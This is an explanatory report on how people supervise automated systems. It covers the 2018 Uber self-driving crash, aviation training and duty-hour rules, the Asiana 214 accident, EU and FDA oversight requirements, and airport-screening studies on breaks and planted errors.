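The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", then "bicycle"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
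| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Begins to steer |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not tell from Herzberg's movement that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

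The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms, but the system gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but they suggest that Uber had removed a useful safeguard.

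### Could an attentive operator have stopped the car?

The car came out of a curve 243 feet and 3.9 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. This estimate seems cautious, because it appears to subtract the stopping time from the 3.9 seconds, and a car covers less ground while braking. A full stop from 44 mph would have taken about 70 feet, leaving 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to react.

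That is enough time for a driver who brakes as soon as she sees a pedestrian. Someone supervising an automated car also has to decide that the car is not going to brake. Suppose she expects it to brake gently, at about a third of full force. The car would have to start braking about 210 feet before the pedestrian, while she could brake fully as late as 70 feet away. At 44 mph, she would have 2.2 seconds between those points to notice that the car was not slowing and press the brake herself.

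Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent. This may have reduced unnecessary interventions during testing, but it also gave operators a reason to wait.

### Cause and blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and most of its findings concern the company. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

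The agency called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She checked the road less than the job required. But participants in complacency experiments usually neglect the automation because they have other assigned work, whereas she was apparently doing something her employer prohibited. The published glance data also cover only one trip. Video from her earlier trips might have shown whether she watched carefully at first and gradually stopped, or had never watched closely when alone.

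Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that her lawyer blamed Uber for putting her in the car without a second employee, while the prosecutor said her one job had been to watch the road. Both points are consistent with the NTSB's findings.

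### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a maximum speed of 25 mph instead of 45. Its main changes were:

- Two people rode in each car again, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.
- Operators could spend no more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. The previous limit was ten hours of driving.
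- New operators received at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they operated a test car, and all operators had to recertify each year.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer delayed braking or discarded an object's earlier positions.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. If the simulation is right, the new software could have prevented her death even with an inattentive operator. Uber introduced the software, the new training and the second operator together, and also lowered the cars' speed, so its later safety record could not show how much the training or the second operator helped.

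### Drivers who looked and still crashed

A camera can detect when an operator looks away, but an operator who watches the road may still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this on a track in Sweden with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving.

Each participant supervised a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car, mostly at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The participant then had about three seconds before reaching the obstacle, although it had also been visible on a bend 14 seconds before the Volvo reached it.

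The researchers first gave 30 people brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for this group. The other 76 people had more instruction and a system that reminded them to watch the road, but their car did not brake for the obstacle.

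| Preparation | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Watch the road | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| 30-minute lesson | Watch the road | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| 30-minute lesson | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Drivers received the lesson up to two weeks before the drive. It explained that the system did not detect objects on the road, and used videos to show what to do in risky situations. The lesson made no statistically significant difference, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a substantial benefit. The reminder to hold the wheel did not measurably help either. Seven of the nine people who crashed in the reminder group had their hands on the wheel.

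The reminders made people look at the road more and eliminated the very long glances away seen in the group without them. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers also have to understand that they need to act. Of the 16 people who crashed after the lesson, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. In the group with the manual, one driver had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would avoid the bag.

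A driver supervising an automated car may react too late even when she is watching the road. In an ordinary car, she knows that she has to brake or steer when she sees an obstacle, but in an automated car she also has to predict what the car will do. If it has braked smoothly behind another vehicle for half an hour, she may reasonably expect it to brake for an obstacle too. By the time she sees that it won't, she may have no time left to act.

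The study's summary describes all 21 people who crashed as having their eyes on the obstacle, which makes looking and acting seem more separate than they were. Of the 16 who crashed after the lesson, six glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. Several who crashed also said they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, even though they had been facing it earlier. Some of them may have looked at it without registering it, as some of the AutoCAMS operators did.

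Participants who crashed reported trusting the car much more than those who did not (6.2 versus 3.8 on a seven-point scale). They gave these ratings after the test, so some who crashed may have been explaining why they had done nothing. Participants knew they were in a test with a safety driver aboard, and some thought hitting the obstacle would probably not be dangerous. The 28% crash rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on a public road.

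The experiment also had no group that drove manually, and some drivers in such a group might have crashed too. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, made that comparison. Drivers using automation began braking or steering significantly later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision.

Halfway through the drive, each of the 16 people with the manual had their car drift into the next lane, and six of them did nothing. Five of the 16 later hit the bag, so seeing the car make one kind of mistake did not reliably prepare them for another. This agrees with the Berlin experiments on failure exposure.

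Uber's operators may have been more prepared to act than Victor's participants, because they worked with an experimental system and had practised emergencies. But the company's rule that they keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls could only speed up their response after they had decided to intervene. Uber could have helped them decide by telling them how far from a pedestrian the car should start to slow, and instructing them to brake if it had not slowed by then.

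### Driver assistance and remote supervision

Many private cars have *Level 2* automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road constantly. Their drivers usually haven't had the kind of training Uber gave its operators. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause two crashes involving such systems, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect and alert disengaged drivers.

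Drivers' accounts suggest that reminders can become routine. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched its automation off. A nudge shows only that a hand is on the wheel. The driver can still expect the car to handle whatever is ahead, as in Victor's experiment.

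In 2019, the NTSB found little consistency in what companies testing self-driving cars disclosed about safety. Sixteen developers had sent voluntary safety reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, while 62 held permits to test in California. The reports varied widely in subject and detail. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make these reports compulsory and assess whether each company adequately monitored its operators' attention.

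The number of cars per person would be an important detail in any such report, especially if the supervisor works remotely. Suppose one person watches video from four cars, five seconds each in turn, and needs 1.5 seconds to recognise a hazard and brake. If a hazard leaves 2.7 seconds to react, as in Tempe, she must be watching that car at some point in the first 1.2 seconds. Even with no video delay, the chance of that is only about 31%. Remote staff can help a car that has stopped at a blocked road, but one person watching several moving cars could not reliably prevent a crash like the one in Tempe.

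## What training and duty limits does the law require, in aviation and for AI?

Uber designed its own operator training and decided how many hours operators could drive. A US airline has much less freedom, because the FAA must approve its training programme and federal regulations fix how often its pilots are tested and how long they may work. For people who supervise AI, European law sets general duties with few numerical requirements, while US law sets hardly any duties.

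### Qualifying to fly

A US airline pilot needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, and a *type rating*, which is a qualification for one type of aircraft. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) added requirements that pilots take a course before getting the certificate and that captains have at least 1,000 hours in airline operations.

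The airline then teaches new pilots its own aircraft and procedures. For jets, *Subpart N—Training Program*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires 120 hours of ground instruction, or 110 for pilots who have taken the new course. It adds two hours on stalls and *upsets*, in which an aircraft pitches or banks far outside its normal range. The FAA can approve fewer hours if an airline justifies the reduction.

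The same rules require 10 hours of training in the aircraft for a first officer and 20 for a captain. An airline can replace these hours with a simulator course that ends in a proficiency check. The pilot then qualifies by flying the required manoeuvres well enough, however long they took to learn.

He then carries passengers under supervision. The Code of Federal Regulations requires 25 hours of this supervised flying for a pilot new to jets, followed by enough ordinary flying to reach 100 hours within 120 days. At least one of the two pilots must have 75 hours on the type, so two newcomers can't fly together. Until the first officer has 100 hours, the captain normally has to make the takeoffs and landings in poor visibility, in strong crosswinds or on a slippery runway.

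### Retesting and practice with failures

A captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and complete either another check or a simulator course every six months. An examiner observes the captain on an ordinary flight once a year. A first officer must complete a check or a simulator course every 12 months. Jet pilots must receive 24 hours of refresher instruction a year, and every pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in a simulator.

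A pilot who fails a proficiency check cannot fly for the airline until they pass one. The airline also has to look for pilots who perform poorly in training or fail repeatedly, give them extra training and track their progress. Many large airlines instead follow the Advanced Qualification Program, under which the FAA approves a training plan based on demonstrated proficiency rather than fixed hours.

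The eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* also requires pilots to practise recovering from a full stall and from upsets in an advanced simulator, flying by hand at very low speed, and keeping control by hand when the airspeed readings become unreliable. They must repeat these exercises every 24 months, and practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months.

The unreliable-airspeed exercise is a form of failure-exposure training, because the pilot must cope with false instrument readings. The Boeing 747 pilots Casner studied evidently needed it, but nobody has shown that the benefit of such training lasts two years.

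The regulation also does not require the failure to come as a surprise. If the instructor announces that the airspeed reading will fail, the pilot practises responding to the failure but not noticing it. The list also leaves out automation that silently stops doing its job, the failure that operators in complacency experiments most often miss.

### The duty to monitor

On most flights, one pilot flies while the other monitors. The eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* requires a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual. Simulator sessions based on realistic flights must also give pilots a chance to demonstrate their monitoring. However, the regulations do not specify how often a pilot should look at the airspeed or how poor a pilot's monitoring must be to fail.

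During taxi, takeoff and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise, pilots may not eat, chat or read anything unrelated to the flight. These restrictions lapse in high-altitude cruise, when the automation usually does most of the flying and little happens. This is a reasonable compromise, since a crew at high altitude generally has more time to correct a mistake and some conversation may keep them alert. But pilots may not use personal phones or laptops at their stations at any point in the flight, except for operational, emergency or approved work purposes.

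### Hours of work and rest

A separate set of rules, Part 117, limits the hours of passenger-airline pilots to reduce fatigue. The limits take account of the body clock, so they vary with when a crew reports for duty. Without a relief pilot, a crew may fly for at most eight or nine hours, depending on the start time. Their total duty may last up to 14 hours if they start in the morning and make only one or two flights, but only nine if they start between midnight and 4 a.m.

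The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* also caps flight time at 100 hours in any 28 days and 1,000 in any 365. A pilot must have ten hours off before each duty period, including a chance to sleep for eight uninterrupted hours. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR 117.25*, a pilot who realises he won't get that chance must tell the airline and may not report for duty until he has had the required rest.

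These rules reduce the risk of fatigue but do little about the vigilance decrement, because they do not require a break after a set time watching the instruments. Uber, by contrast, introduced a compulsory break after two hours in the driver's seat. The rules give pilots time to sleep, but pilots may not be able to sleep then, especially in the middle of the day. Cargo airlines can choose to stay under older, generally looser rules, although their pilots often fly at night.

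Nuclear plant operators may work longer than pilots. Part 26 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations allows them to work up to 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days. They must normally have ten hours off between shifts and 34 consecutive hours off in every nine days, and their average hours over several weeks are also limited. By the end of a 16-hour shift, an operator has been awake long enough for lapses of attention to become more likely. The plant can waive the limits when it needs staff to prevent or deal with a safety problem. An executive order of May 2025 requires the commission to revise its regulations as a whole, so these limits may change.

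### The accidents behind the rules

Congress and the FAA tightened many of these rules after a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. The crew of a Colgan Air turboprop let its speed fall while the autopilot was flying. When the control column shook to warn of a stall, the captain pulled back instead of pushing forward, and the aircraft stalled. All 49 people aboard and one on the ground died.

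In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require more experience of first officers, better stall training and new limits on pilots' hours. The experience requirement has the weakest connection to the Colgan crash, since both pilots already had well over 1,500 hours. The stall training is much more clearly related. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) added training in recovering from stalls and upsets and put more emphasis on flying by hand. The agency's later guidance, *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015), covers how to train and test pilots' responses to approaching and full stalls.

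The crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 showed the danger of unreliable airspeed readings. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. It fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

The ban on personal devices followed an incident in October 2009, when the two pilots of Northwest Flight 188 flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis while they discussed a new scheduling system on their laptops. They had been out of radio contact for over an hour, but nobody was hurt. Congress banned personal use of such devices in the cockpit in 2012, and the FAA added the ban to its regulations in 2014.

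Each of these rules addresses a recognisable action, such as pulling back in a stall or opening a laptop. But the Colgan crew also failed to watch their airspeed, and the Northwest crew failed to follow their route. A regulator can require pilots to monitor the flight, but it is much harder to check whether they do. The next major US accident exposed this weakness.

### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The weather was clear and the aircraft was working normally. But the airport had switched off the radio beam that guides aircraft down to that runway at the right angle, so the crew had to judge their descent mainly by eye.

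The captain at the controls had almost 10,000 hours of flying experience, but fewer than 45 in the 777. Beside him sat an instructor who was supervising a trainee captain for the first time, and a third pilot sat behind them. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the approach went wrong in four steps:

1. The aircraft was too high, so the captain selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. But the crew had already set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft began to climb towards it.
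2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, this put the *autothrottle*, which normally adjusts engine power to keep the chosen speed, into a state called HOLD, in which it stopped controlling speed. The display showed the change, but none of the pilots noticed.
3. At 500 feet the aircraft was close to its target speed of 137 knots, but it was descending too fast with its engines at idle. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing, and they continued.
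4. The speed fell to about 103 knots. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The crew tried to climb away when they were already below 100 feet, which was too late.

The NTSB's probable cause included the mismanaged descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, inadequate explanations of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, the captain's lack of training in visual approaches, poor supervision by the instructor, and fatigue (it was almost 3:30 a.m. in Seoul).

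The captain had believed that the autothrottle would always stop the speed from falling too low. This was a reasonable inference, because the 777's autothrottle can usually "wake up" and add power even when it is not engaged, but it does not do so in HOLD mode. Asiana's policy also encouraged pilots to use as much automation as possible, which gave them little practice at flying by hand and few chances to discover gaps in their understanding.

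Better training on HOLD could have corrected the captain's belief, but it would not necessarily have made anyone look at the airspeed. Every airline pilot already knows to watch it on final approach. The NTSB attributed the lapse to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The evidence for complacency is stronger here than in many cases, because pilots have to check their speed almost continuously just before landing and this crew clearly checked too little, though workload and fatigue may account for much of it.

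It isn't clear that more hours of training would have helped. Asiana required 60 hours and 20 flights of supervised flying on the new aircraft type, while US rules require 25 hours for a captain moving to another jet. The captain crashed during this supervised period, with an instructor beside him. Practice with the specific problem he encountered would have been more useful than more routine flights.

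The NTSB asked for better training on the autothrottle and more flying by hand. It also calculated that a design change, letting the wake-up function work in HOLD, would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact. This might have prevented the crash even if the crew had noticed nothing.

### What the FAA could not measure

In January 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*. It found that the FAA had no adequate process for assessing whether pilots could monitor automation and fly by hand. The agency did not know how often airline pilots flew manually, and had not ensured that airline training focused enough on manual skills.

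The inspector general recommended that the FAA define measures of monitoring that airlines could use to train and assess pilots, and set standards for judging whether pilots get enough practice flying by hand. The FAA agreed, and published its fullest guidance almost seven years later, in November 2022, as Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management*. In it, the FAA treats monitoring, flying by hand and managing automation as related skills that airlines should teach together, and encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

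Advisory circulars are not binding, so an airline can meet its legal duties in another way. A harder problem is that an examiner can hear whether the monitoring pilot calls out a low speed, but cannot easily tell whether a silent pilot checked the speed and found it correct or never looked. A simulator session could distinguish the two by introducing a small, unannounced speed error and timing the response, but the general rules on monitoring do not require that test.

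### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply AI systems (*providers*) and the organisations that use them (*deployers*). The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it gives recommendations for human decisions.

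Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It does not specify training hours, a syllabus, a test or a retraining date. A hospital that gives its radiologists a one-hour talk on automation bias could claim to have complied, and it will be hard to tell whether it has until regulators or courts rule on such cases.

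Article 14's reference to awareness is its weakest part psychologically. Awareness may help, but a warning on a screen could satisfy the article, and warnings alone had little effect in the experiments on training.

The Act also leaves out some of the conditions for good oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier proposal that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Articles 14 and 26 cover the first two fairly well. An exhausted overseer lacks the third, but the Act has no rule on overseers' working hours. General EU limits on working time still apply to most employees, though they weren't designed for this kind of work.

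Overseers also need enough time. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A deployer that gave trained staff a similar workload would probably get poor oversight and could breach its duty to support them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, which is a more demanding test than whether the overseer has attended a course.

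Article 14 sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely from a face or another physical feature. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent and trained people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The requirement resembles having two pilots in a cockpit, but it works only if the second person really checks, and having a partner made little difference to the students Skitka studied.

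Article 4 covers AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. As adopted in 2024, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient *AI literacy*, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. It took effect in February 2025 and, again, required no fixed course or test.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission had argued that companies could not prepare without technical standards, which were late.

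The Commission's original Omnibus proposal left the oversight requirements of Articles 14 and 26 largely alone but would have weakened Article 4. It would have replaced companies' direct duty on AI literacy with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage it. Employers should therefore check the amended Article 4 rather than rely on the 2024 wording. Article 26 separately covers training for people who oversee high-risk systems, whatever Article 4 now requires of employers in general.

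### Software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, not how doctors practise, so its guidance on clinical decision software deals mainly with whether a program counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a health professional's decision does not count as one if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must offer recommendations to a professional, and must let her independently review their basis so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

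Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it remains a device. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug, with its reasons and sources, may be exempt. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA cited automation bias as a reason for caution, particularly when a doctor has little time to decide. It treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. A revision in January 2026 relaxed this where only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the doctor can review the basis for it.

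The exemption requires that a doctor be able to check the advice, but not that she actually check it. This is a sensible way to classify software, because a regulator can inspect a program more easily than a doctor's habits. But it is a weak safeguard against automation bias, because people can open the evidence and still accept a wrong answer, as many did in the AutoCAMS experiments.

The guidance also does not require doctors who use exempt software to complete a set number of training hours or be retested. Hospitals can set their own requirements, and the FDA can ask the maker of a regulated device to provide instructions or training, but neither is a national qualification for supervising medical AI.

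### The regimes compared

| | US airline jet pilots | Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU | US doctors using decision software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 110 or 120 hours on the ground, then simulator training and 25 supervised hours | "Necessary" training, no set hours | No federal requirement specific to AI |
| Practice with failures | Stalls, upsets and unreliable airspeed, every 24 months | Not specified | Not specified |
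| Retesting | Every 6 or 12 months, sometimes by simulator course instead of a check | Not specified | Not specified |
| Duty limits | 8 or 9 hours of flying without relief; 9 to 14 hours of duty | None specific to oversight | None in FDA guidance |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for accidents and serious incidents; voluntary and confidential for lesser errors | Providers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Compulsory for serious harm if the software is a device; the exemption removes this duty |

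The EU duties in the middle column start only in December 2027 or August 2028. The comparison also favours aviation because its rules cover a profession with one main task, while the AI laws have to cover many different jobs. A single number of training hours would make little sense for both a benefits officer and a radiologist. But the Act could have required deployers to test overseers repeatedly on the system's known errors without setting a training length.

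### How much of aviation is worth copying?

The argument for copying aviation is that even experienced pilots must regularly prove to examiners that they are still competent, and those who fail have to stop flying. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users of AI and point out that driver assistance is far from having them. Drivers sometimes receive new features through a software update with written notes but no exam. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to reduce misuse of its steering system, using an update that came with an optional text summary but no training.

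Aviation takes changes to the machine more seriously. If the FAA finds that a variant of an aircraft differs enough from the one a pilot knows, the pilot must take *differences training* before flying it. This may be the easiest aviation requirement to apply to AI. Before radiologists start using a new version of an AI, their hospital could give them a set of cases that the new version gets wrong.

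Aviation's safety record is weaker evidence for its training rules than it seems. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Most of that improvement came before US airlines had to begin the full stall and unreliable-airspeed exercises in March 2019, so the exercise requirement cannot explain it.

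Older forms of training probably contributed, since simulators and lessons in teamwork spread during the same decades. But so did more reliable engines, warnings of nearby terrain and aircraft, better weather information and the investigation of accidents. Nobody randomly assigned airlines to different training rules, so the share each contributed is unknown. This matters because, in the Asiana crash, a trained crew lost an aircraft that a small change to the autothrottle might have saved.

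Aviation also relies heavily on crews of two, although a second pilot is expensive and does not guarantee that errors are caught. The Asiana flight that crashed had three pilots in the cockpit. Additional pilots may still prevent many errors that never reach an accident report, so one crash is little evidence of their average value. An organisation that trained AI overseers like pilots but had each of them work alone would leave out this second check.

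Aviation's reporting rules are easier to transfer to AI. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system to which US pilots can report their own mistakes, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The AI Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. A radiologist who catches a dangerous AI error before it hurts anyone does not have to report it as a serious incident. If overseers caught 199 of every 200 dangerous errors, a system that recorded only harm would miss those 199, even though others could learn from them.

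The staff time required limits how widely employers could copy pilots' training. If a hospital gave 40 radiologists the 24 hours of refresher instruction that a jet pilot receives each year, it would use 960 hours, about half of one full-time job. For a company with 10,000 employees who use a language model, the same training would take 240,000 hours, or about 125 full-time jobs. That could be worthwhile for people whose missed errors can kill, but not for everyone who uses a chatbot to summarise meetings.

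For people who oversee high-stakes AI, the most promising parts of aviation training to copy are practice with the system's own failures, unexpected tests, and retraining when the system changes. The case for a fixed number of classroom hours is weaker, because extra practice did little to reduce missed failures in laboratory studies.

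## Which measures other than training reduce missed errors?

Employers can also change the job, for example by shortening each watch or by requiring operators to reach their own answer before they see the machine's. Some of the best field evidence comes from airport security, where screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives.

### Breaks and rotation

European rules allow a baggage screener to inspect images for up to 20 minutes before taking a ten-minute break or moving to another task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that this limit did not come from research on baggage screening. A security expert told them that it was probably based on vigilance experiments.

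An earlier laboratory study, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), tested professional screeners for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked without a break. Performance did not decline in either group. The breaks made the work less distressing but did not improve detection.

The 2023 study tested this at an airport for four months. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while another 19 screeners worked for about 20 minutes at a time. Software added pictures of weapons to the images of some bags. The first group found 85.5% of these weapons, and the second found 85.7%.

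With so few screeners, the true difference could be four or five percentage points in either direction. The longer sessions also averaged only 35 minutes, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and other duties often interrupted them. So most of the evidence is about sessions of 30 or 40 minutes, not a full hour. The screeners said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes on average.

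When bags arrived quickly, detection did fall during a session. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues describe, found the same pattern. Screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of the added weapons at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so their miss rate more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. Slowing the queue at busy times might therefore help as much as a break.

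Breaks take staff time. An airport needs 30 screeners to keep 20 screens in use if each screener takes a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, and 25 if the break comes after every 40 minutes. Rotation takes much less staff time, because screeners do other useful work while away from the screen.

These results do not justify long watches over reliable automation. A screener has to decide on every bag, whereas someone supervising an autopilot may have nothing to decide for hours. Mackworth's clock test is closer to supervising an autopilot, and half an hour of rest completely restored performance on that test.

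A period of manual work may help people who supervise automation more than rest does. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the flight simulation in which people manage fuel while an automated routine monitors the gauges. Partway through, some participants monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the routine resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. Manual work also lets operators practice a skill they may need in an emergency.

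### Planting errors for people to find

The software that added weapons to the bags is called *threat image projection*. Airports typically use it on 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows her whether it added the item. If it did, she examines the bag again with the item removed.

Planted items let an airport measure detection. They also make targets less rare, which helps because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose an AI system makes one error in 1,000 outputs. If an employer adds 20 outputs with known errors, the operator checks 1,020 outputs containing 21 errors, so the error rate rises from 0.1% to about 2%.

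If a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful, an ideal observer who knew only these error rates would need evidence of 999 to 1 in favour of an error before reporting it at the 0.1% rate, but only about 48 to 1 at the 2% rate. At the higher rate, she should therefore report more real errors, but also report more correct outputs as errors.

The cost depends on how much her behaviour changes. These figures are invented, except that the planted errors are those in the example:

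| Per 1,000 ordinary outputs | No planted errors | 20 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the real error | 70% | 85% |
| False alarms | 10 | 20 |
| Time reviewing ordinary outputs | 1,000 minutes | 1,080 minutes |
| Time reviewing planted errors | – | 20 minutes |
| Time investigating false alarms, at 10 minutes each | 100 minutes | 200 minutes |

The planted errors add 200 minutes of work and result in 0.15 more real errors being caught, so each additional catch takes about 22 hours. That is worthwhile if a missed error would take a month to repair, but not if it would take an afternoon.

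### Do planted errors help people find real ones?

Laboratory experiments suggest that planting targets for people to find can reduce the number of real targets they miss. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Each student did one block without planted targets and one with them, and the software told students whether they had found each planted target. With planted targets, students found significantly more of the ordinary ones, but they also took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T.

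False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so Becker and colleagues concluded that the students had become more sensitive, not just readier to report a target. But when false alarms are that rare, a change in the response criterion can go undetected, as Thomson, Besner and Smilek pointed out about vigilance tasks. The students also saw far more planted targets than a screener does. When the researchers scattered the planted targets through the block, a quarter of all displays contained a T.

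In a later experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit was larger for the letter that was planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. Planting invented references in an AI's reports might therefore make staff better at noticing invented references but not wrong doses. Failure-exposure training has the same limitation.

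Planting targets can also produce more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked volunteers to look for simulated tumours, which appeared in 4% of the images. In one arrangement, two people examined every image. In the other, one person examined each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%.

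The planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same in both arrangements. In a version of the task with letters, people with planted targets took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, while those without took 13.5 seconds. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. But they compared planting targets with adding a second reader, not with one person working without planted targets, so the result does not show that planting is useless. Both arrangements also used additional reviewers, and only 14 people did the initial searching.

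*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest set of airport data on planted images, 1.2 million of them seen by 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, so the images are a useful measure of skill. But the airport used them throughout, so the data cannot show whether screeners would have missed more real weapons without them.

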